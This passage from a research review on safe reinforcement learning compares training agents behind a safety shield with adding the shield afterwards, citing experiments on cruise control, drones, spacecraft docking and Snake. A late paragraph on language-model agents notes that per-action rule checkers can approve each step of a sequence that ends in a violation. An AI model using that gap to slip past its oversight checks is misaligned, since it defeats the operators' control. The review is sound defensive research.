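Post-shielding did better in the thesis's version of the random walk. The shield intervened about once per run of 8 or 9 moves. Post-shielded agents trained with a penalty of 10 had lower costs than unshielded agents trained with penalties of 100 or 1,000. If no shield is available during training, it may therefore be better to train with a mild penalty and add a shield later than to rely on a severe penalty alone.

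### Whether a better replacement rule can close the gap

When the shield blocks an action in the cruise control system, two allowed actions may remain. Brorholt and colleagues used this system to test whether a better choice of replacement action could improve the performance of post-shielding. They took a strategy trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10 and compared random replacement with three alternatives, using 4,000 further episodes to optimize the choice.

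| Arrangement | Cost | Change in cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-shielding, random replacement | 11,371 | – | 13.50 |
| Post-shielding, minimising interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 |
| Post-shielding, minimising cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 |
| Post-shielding, following the agent's Q-values | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 |
| Pre-shielding | 6,912 | −39.2% | – |

(The paper prints the change for Q-values as −1.1%, but its own cost figures show an increase.)

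Minimising the cost closed only about 14% of the gap between random replacement and pre-shielding. It also raised the number of interventions by 29%, while the rule with the fewest interventions had the highest cost. This may be because a car that follows closely reaches the edge of the safe set more often and needs more corrections. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much a shield reduces performance.

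Picking replacements by Q-value is equivalent to masking, so the Q-value row shows the effect of masking only at deployment. The cost was 66% higher than with pre-shielding, which masks from the start of training. For this task, when the agent gets the shield matters much more than whether the shield acts before or after the agent's choice.

The low crash penalty probably enlarges the gap. A penalty of 10 is small compared with a cost of several thousand, so the unshielded agent had little reason to avoid crashes while it learned. A higher penalty might have produced a more cautious strategy that needed less correction. The plots include higher penalties, and the paper's general conclusion still favors pre-shielding, but the replacement rules are compared only at a penalty of 10.

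The evidence also comes from one research group and one learning tool, and the systems have few variables. The 2023 experiment did not include an agent trained with a correcting shield, so the thesis's small test is the only one from Aalborg that did. Experiments with other algorithms and with continuous actions are therefore especially useful.

### An independent test with a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the same question with a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, using a controller trained with PPO. In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. The reward at each step was highest when the drone was exactly on the path, and a perfect flight would have earned 250 points. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so following the path exactly would have taken the drone outside it.

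They changed training in three ways:

- The filter corrected the agent's actions during training.
- The agent paid a penalty that grew with the square of each correction.
- Every episode started in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe.

The baseline agents trained with none of these changes. Some of them received a penalty for breaking the limits, and the researchers tried several penalty sizes for both groups. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from the same 100 starting states. In the main comparison, every agent flew with the filter on, so the baselines were post-shielded.

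The researchers also flew a real drone on a flat figure-eight, five times for each controller. Here a perfect score was 375. The table gives the best average in each group:

| | Filter added later, no penalty in training | Filter added later, best penalty | Filter used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone (maximum 250) | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 |
| Real drone (maximum 375) | 263.5 | 311.7 | 316.1 |

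Training with the filter improved the return by about 7% in simulation and 20% on the real drone compared with the baseline that had no penalty. Compared with the best penalised baseline, it improved the return by less than 2% in both cases. (For the simulation, the paper's text gives slightly larger improvements of 7.3% and 2.0%.)

The 39% in the cruise control experiment is a reduction in cost, while the much smaller drone percentages are increases in a score with a fixed maximum, so they are not directly comparable. The shortfall from the maximum score is more like a cost. Training with the filter reduced this shortfall by 28% in simulation and 47% on the real drone compared with the baseline without a penalty, and by 10% and 7% compared with the best penalised baseline.

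The drone results are compatible with the cruise control table, where the unshielded agent's penalty was very weak. They also suggest that a good penalty can recover most of what post-shielding loses, which didn't happen with the bouncing ball. The tasks may explain the difference. The drone follows a fixed path, and a small correction usually leaves it close to that path, whereas a forced hit can disrupt the ball's timing for many steps.

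The small advantage of filter-trained agents over penalised agents also depends on tuning the correction penalty well. On the real drone, a filter-trained agent with a correction penalty ten times as large scored 305.5, less than the penalised baseline. In simulation, the agent with the largest correction penalty scored 202.4, below two of the baselines.

In simulation, the filter-trained agent with the highest return flew less smoothly than the penalised baseline with the highest return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how fast the drone's commands changed. This value was 7.5 for the filter-trained agent, 4.7 for the penalised baseline and 16.4 for the baseline without a penalty. Larger correction penalties gave smoother flight but lower returns.

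The comparison supports the whole training procedure more strongly than filtering alone, because the agents trained with the filter also started from safe states and were penalised for corrections. When the researchers tested the changes separately, safe starting states clearly improved both learning speed and the final return. Penalising corrections also raised the return, depending on the size of the penalty. The main effect of filtering was to remove nearly all violations during training. Combining all three changes worked best.

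The filter made learning faster when combined with the other changes. The fastest filter-trained agent reached 80% of its final return in about a seventh of the training steps the fastest baseline needed. The filter's advantage may therefore be larger in short training runs than the final scores suggest.

### A large study with a different conclusion

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* that the most effective approach was to train without a filter and penalise violations. Run time assurance is another name for a component that monitors a controller and intervenes to keep the system safe.

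The study was a response to unfair comparisons in earlier work. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published results, they found that some researchers had given easier starting states only to the safe learning methods, or had tuned only those methods. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton's team accounted for such differences. The later drone study has a similar weakness, since only its filter-trained agents started every training episode in a safe state.

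Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking a spacecraft in three dimensions. They used ten random seeds per setting and two algorithms, PPO and the off-policy method soft actor-critic (SAC). Some agents trained without a filter, with or without a penalty for violations. Others trained with a filter and received no penalty, received a penalty for each intervention, or learned from the corrected action instead of their own. The researchers tested every trained agent 100 times, with the filter on and with it off.

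They ranked the methods by performance with the filter off. This test is right for controllers that need to work without the filter, but it puts agents that learned to rely on one at a disadvantage. In one version of the two-dimensional docking task, PPO agents trained with the filter and without a penalty docked in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. Pre-shielding assumes that the filter stays on after training, so the 34% figure isn't evidence against it.

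Still, the study contains evidence against a general advantage for pre-shielding. In the same docking task, the agents trained without a filter but with a penalty docked successfully whether the filter was on or off. Adding the filter after training, which is post-shielding, apparently did little harm to their performance.

In three-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with a filter but without a penalty for its interventions docked in only 50% of tests, even with the filter on. Adding a small penalty for each intervention raised the success rate to 89%. The result of pre-shielding can thus depend heavily on how the agent learns from corrections.

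The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with Aalborg. The safety rule for docking limits the spacecraft's speed more tightly as it approaches its target, to about 0.24 metres per second at 20 metres. To dock, the craft has to be slower than 0.2 metres per second within that distance, so an agent that learns to dock has already learned much of what the rule requires. The best behavior in the pendulum task is also well inside the safe set.

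A penalised agent can learn a good docking strategy that rarely needs correction. In the cruise control and drone tasks, however, the highest rewards are near or beyond the edge of the safe set, so the filter is likely to intervene where the agent's expected reward is highest.

Similarly, in Oh and colleagues' two driving tasks, the filter with the stopping check sped up learning much more in the circle task than in the goal task. The reward for speed in the circle task pushes the car towards the walls, whereas the shortest route in the goal task often avoids the obstacles anyway.

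The learning algorithm may also matter. With PPO, agents trained with a filter and penalised for its interventions often outperformed penalised agents trained without one, even when Hamilton and colleagues tested both without a filter. The results with SAC were less favourable to the filter, but the designers of the docking tasks had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind, and SAC struggled to learn docking. Training with the shield helped a great deal in the Aalborg experiment with the ball, which used Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm like SAC, so using an off-policy algorithm is not enough to explain a poor result.

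### Tests that leave out post-shielding

Many studies of shielded training never test adding the shield to an agent that trained without one. Pranger and Könighofer, for example, compared shielded agents only with unshielded ones. This comparison can show that a shield is useful, but not when to introduce it.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, came close to a full comparison. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a flat world with randomly placed obstacles. The researchers trained it with a safety filter, with a penalty for unsafe proposals, with both or with neither. These are the success rates in 1,000 test environments:

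| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The two missing results are for post-shielding. A filter would presumably prevent many of the collisions by the agents in the last two rows, but the robot might then stop in front of an obstacle and never reach its goal. Testing this would have needed no further training, because the agents already existed.

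Yang and colleagues were mainly interested in robots that could work without a filter after training, which explains their choice of tests. Adding the penalty made the biggest difference for these robots and hardly changed the success rate of robots that kept their filter.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) has a different problem, because its test removed the shield and the associated penalty together. The controller decides both what to do and how long to wait before its next decision, with the aim of communicating as rarely as possible. Without the shield and penalty, the interval between decisions fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The paper credits the shield with helping both during training and at deployment, but the test can't show how much the shield and the penalty each contributed, or how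 the controller would have done with a shield added later.

### Recent work with learned filters

Some recent studies of pre-shielding use learned safety filters. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses one for robots that compete in a touchdown game. Each robot uses the same filter in training and in play, which the paper calls critical to its approach. Training with the filter lets the robot learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, which an opponent could exploit.

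*FAITH* (2026) provides a more direct test. It trains a filter and a PPO agent together, and the agent normally learns from what happens after the filter's corrections. When the researchers removed this part of the training, the agent's return fell. The paper attributes this to PPO no longer adapting to the filter, which agrees with the results from Aalborg and the drone.

Safety also fell slightly in this test. The filter learns from the agent's experience, and an agent that doesn't adapt to the filter may propose more unsafe actions. The paper suggests that the resulting data made it harder to learn a good filter. The lower return could therefore come partly from a worse filter.

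A second experiment in *FAITH* avoids that problem for the agents that train with a filter. The researchers kept the finished filter fixed and trained a PPO agent with it from the start. In both test environments, this agent performed about as well as the one that had learned together with the filter, so PPO can adapt to a filter it did not help shape. Measuring the effect of timing alone would also require adding the same fixed filter to a PPO agent that had trained without it.

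## What training behind a shield costs, and when a shield must come later

The good results of pre-shielding come from agents that keep their shield after training. These agents depend on the shield, which matters if an engineer removes it, computes it from a wrong model or makes it too cautious. In some projects, training behind a shield also isn't possible.

### Why the shield has to stay on

Masking leaves the scores of forbidden actions almost untouched. Suppose an agent gives each of four actions a score of 1, and the shield forbids one of them. Training raises the score of the best permitted action to 3 and lowers the other two to 0. With the mask, the agent then takes the best action 91% of the time. Without the mask, it takes the forbidden action with probability

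$$\frac{e^1}{e^3 + e^0 + e^0 + e^1} \approx 11\%,$$

because that action still has its original score. After 20 visits to such a state, there is about a 90% chance that it has taken the forbidden action at least once.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, observed this effect in a small strategy game. Their masks excluded invalid actions, such as giving orders to a unit that doesn't exist, not dangerous ones. The agents reached a return of 40 on every map with the mask on, but when it was removed, the return fell to 33.5 on a 4×4 map, 25.9 on a 10×10 map and about 17 on two larger maps. Larger maps have more invalid actions, and each keeps some probability. On the 16×16 map, the agent chose an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. An invalid choice only wastes a step in this game, but in a safety problem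 a single forbidden action could cause a crash.

The agents had still learned a lot about the task. On the three larger maps, agents trained with a penalty for invalid actions instead of a mask never averaged a return above 1.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested dangerous actions in a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield blocked moves with more than a 1% risk of a collision within its lookahead. In some training runs, the agent also received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked, whether or not it had proposed that action. These are the wins in 1,000 games for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent:

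| Training | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Looser shield (50% risk) and penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agent trained without a shield did best when the shield was off. The differences with the shield on were small enough to be due to chance, so post-shielding did not measurably reduce performance in this game.

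The penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield blocks actions several moves before a possible collision, which makes it harder for the agent to connect the penalty with the danger.

A strong enough penalty worked better in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests on a simulated drone. The agent that did best under the filter scored 214 points with the filter on and 31 with it off. An agent with a correction penalty ten times as large averaged 211 points either way, although its results varied much more without the filter. Even the large penalty did not make the agent safe without the filter, since every agent in the study then broke the limits at least sometimes.

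### Phasing the shield out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, let the agent continue learning after they removed the shield. Their six grid-world tasks give the agent incomplete information about its position or surroundings. The shield was active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. An episode can have at most one violation, and the table gives averages over the six tasks:

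| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, the agent broke the rule in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Phasing the shield out worked much better, with 27 violations, probably because the agent could receive a few penalties while the shield still blocked most forbidden actions. That count may slightly overstate how well this method works, since the shield was still active part of the time.

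These results seem to contradict the Snake experiment, where agents trained with a shield did worse after it was removed than agents trained without one. But the Snake agents had no chance to learn after losing their shield, while Carr and colleagues' agents had thousands of episodes to do so. The grid worlds also gave few rewards, and unshielded agents often failed to learn the task.

Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield mainly when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. Five violations may be acceptable in that case, but a controller that commits them is not guaranteed to be safe.

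*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) goes further and says that a shield "may be discarded" once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is true if the policy contains only permitted actions. For a small finite system, an engineer could store the agent's preferred permitted action for every state in a table and would then need no separate shield. A neural network trained with a mask still needs the mask, because its output changes without it.

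### When the shield is too cautious

Even a shield that stays on can reduce performance by blocking useful actions. The loss can depend heavily on the permitted risk, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows with a delivery drone that the wind can blow into buildings. Each grid cell has a wind direction, and at each step the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The threshold shield looks 20 steps ahead.

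| Risk limit | Path the agent learned | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest path, close to the buildings | Slower, with more crashes |
| 3% or 5% | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Faster, with the highest rewards |
| 0% | Around a building, the longest path | Lower final reward |

The limit of zero has such a large effect because it rules out any risk of a crash, however small. Suppose the drone would hit a wall on some route only if two gusts in a row pushed it there. The chance of this is $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, so the shield with a limit of 3% would permit the route and the one with a limit of zero would not.

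This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter leaves the best safe policy available. In their theorem, a policy is safe only if it never risks a failure, and the route between the buildings carries a small risk. An operator who can't accept any risk should therefore take the longer route.

A shield may also block safe actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in an approximate shield can remove the best safe action. While the faulty shield is active, neither a pre-shielded nor a post-shielded agent can use that action. Once an engineer corrects the shield, an agent that trained without a shield may already know how to use the action, but a pre-shielded agent has never tried it and would need more training.

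Changing the shield during training can reduce this problem. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) introduces its shield gradually. In one environment, the shield was active in every other episode after the first 20 and in every episode after the first 30. The risk threshold also fell from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. A gradual introduction gives the agent some experience of dangerous states but allows more accidents early on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the opposite schedule, in which the shield becomes more permissive as the agent improves.

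Restricting exploration can also help an agent learn. In one maze tested by Carr and colleagues, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. The benefit was much smaller in a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, because the shield kept it out of danger but did little to guide it to the exit.

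### When the model is wrong or out of date

The shield's guarantee holds only if its model is correct. If an operator installs a stronger pump in the water tank but keeps the old shield, the tank may overflow whether or not the agent trained with the shield.

The agent's training affects how often it gets into such a situation. If opening the valve at high levels saves energy, a pre-shielded agent may have learned to do so right up to the shield's limit. An agent trained without a shield, but with a penalty for overflows, may have learned to keep some distance from the limit. Keeping that distance could prevent some overflows with the new pump, but it provides no guarantee, because the agent learned to do it with the old pump.

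A shield that fails completely has the same effect as one that is turned off. With the shield off in the Snake games, the agent trained without one did best. Its advantage would probably be smaller if the shield were only partly wrong.

A pre-shielded agent can sometimes learn to avoid the gaps in its shield. If it trains on the real tank with the new pump, it will experience overflows that the shield fails to prevent, but it can learn from them only if the reward penalizes them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that designers can simplify the reward by leaving out whatever the shield enforces. Keeping the penalty seems wiser, since a correct shield with a hard guarantee would never let the agent incur it. But if the training simulator contains the same error as the shield, neither kind of agent can discover it.

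Some errors in the model do no harm. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield with a hard guarantee doesn't need the right probabilities. Extra transitions are also harmless if the rule only forbids bad states. But if the rule also requires that the agent can reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra one could add a route to the goal that doesn't exist in reality.

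Engineers can also update the model. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes an earlier method that adjusts the transition probabilities to match observed behavior and computes a new shield at regular intervals. The paper's own method also learns the structure of the model. Such methods can follow a changing environment, but they update the model only after the system has behaved in a way that the old model didn't predict.

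*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording which safety claims depend on which parts of a system. It proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have a barrier independent of the learned policy, such as a mechanical stop or a separate safety filter. If eight of ten critical hazards have such a barrier, a new policy may require new safety evidence for the other two. The evidence for a barrier can also become invalid if the camera, firmware or workplace layout changes.

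Another approach is to learn how safe an action is without a complete model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do this for "options", which are sequences of actions such as driving to the next intersection. A logic program gives the probability that each single step is safe, and the safety of an option $o$ started in state $s$ is the expected product over its $T$ steps:

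$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

An option with five steps that are each 98% safe is therefore about 90% safe. The agent learns to estimate this product from experience, so the shield can steer it away from a road that is safe at first but dangerous further along.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city with ten random seeds. On the larger map, a shield that learned its estimates during training reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same options, and by 83% compared with an agent that learned under a safety constraint. A shield with estimates learned beforehand allowed almost no violations, although gathering the experience for those estimates may itself involve accidents.

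This kind of shield is weaker because it makes dangerous options less likely but doesn't block them. If an agent is equally inclined towards two options that are 99% and 10% safe, it will still choose the dangerous one about 9% of the time. The safety estimates can also be wrong, and the experiments assumed correct rules and perfect sensors.

For agents built on language models, rule enforcement mostly means checking individual actions. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a second agent that compares each proposed action with a set of logical rules, using the current observation and the history. It returns a verdict, a list of broken rules and an explanation. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) calls filtering finished actions fragile and proposes giving unsafe actions zero probability while the model generates its output, which is a form of masking. Both approaches require knowing which actions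 are unsafe. In the water tank, the backward computation identifies them from a complete list of what can happen next, but no such list exists for an agent that browses the web or edits files. A check may therefore approve every step of a sequence that ends in a violation, like the tank filter that looks only one second ahead. Baheri and Wei's method gives a bound over several steps, but only if an engineer can describe the state by a fixed list of facts and name every possible outcome.

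### When the shield has to come later

Post-shielding is the obvious choice for a controller that the engineer can't retrain, such as a purchased one. As *Towards Responsible AI* formally defines it, a correcting shield needs only the history, the current observation and the agent's proposed action.

The safety rule may also change after training. Suppose the tank's valve must now keep each setting for five seconds instead of three. The shield then permits opening the valve only up to 89 litres instead of 93, and closing it only from 6 litres instead of 4. An agent that trained behind the old shield has not trained with the new one, so it is in the same position as a post-shielded agent. If it rarely opens the valve between 90 and 93 litres or closes it at 4 or 5, it may not need retraining.

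A learning algorithm that can't accept masks is a weaker reason to wait, because a shield can also correct actions during training, for instance through Pranger and Könighofer's correcting wrapper. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), training without masks can make an agent less likely to choose valid actions. When the agent learns that an action is invalid in the states it visits, a shared neural network can also lower that action's probability in states it hasn't visited, where the action may be valid and useful.

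A slow shield can make training impractical. A shield that only looks up permitted actions in a table adds little time, but some shields compute them while the system runs. In Snake, computing the shield for one decision took less than a second for lookaheads of up to 17 steps, but more than 10 seconds on average for lookaheads close to 30. At 10 seconds each, a million decisions would take about 116 days without parallel computing. The same delay may be acceptable once the controller is deployed. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of factory robots, whose individual tasks can take minutes.

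The time per step can be misleading, because a shielded agent may need fewer steps. In the main drone simulation of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the full training procedure with the filter took about five times as long per step as ordinary training. But agents trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps, and so in about half the time. To pass a return of 200, they needed 40% of the steps, or about twice the time. In a more detailed simulator, where each step was slower, the filter added only about 2 milliseconds to a 14-millisecond step.

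Any training without a shield also requires a place where accidents are acceptable. Drone agents that trained without a filter or penalty broke the limits in 83% of training steps. The best penalty reduced this only to 67%, compared with 0.2% with the filter. Training without the filter is therefore possible in a simulator but hardly with a real drone.

### Retraining with the shield

If the engineer can still train the controller, the agent can first learn without the shield and then continue learning with the shield active. The agent can keep what it knows about the task while it corrects the estimates that relied on forbidden actions.

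This can be quick when only a few estimates are wrong. In the earlier route example, the unshielded agent expects the short road to cost 3, but with the shield it costs 11. The long road costs 6. If the agent restricts its update to permitted actions and closes 10% of the gap after each trip, its estimate for the short road after $n$ trips is

$$11 - 8 \cdot 0.9^n.$$

This exceeds 6 after five trips, and the agent switches to the long road. A real controller may have many more wrong estimates, and it must explore enough to discover better routes. It may also have to learn about states it rarely visited before.

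*ShieldNN* (2020) provides some indirect evidence. It retrained driving agents for 500 episodes on a city road, with or without a safety filter, after they had trained for 6,000 episodes on a highway. Both kinds of agent could still avoid obstacles in 200 test episodes, which suggests that a controller can adapt to a new environment in a fraction of its original training time. However, the experiment changed the road instead of adding a shield to an agent that had never had one, so it doesn't show how far retraining can make up for the loss that post-shielding causes. Another agent, which had originally trained without obstacles, could not complete the new track even after the 500 episodes, so brief retraining may not be enough if the original training left out something important.
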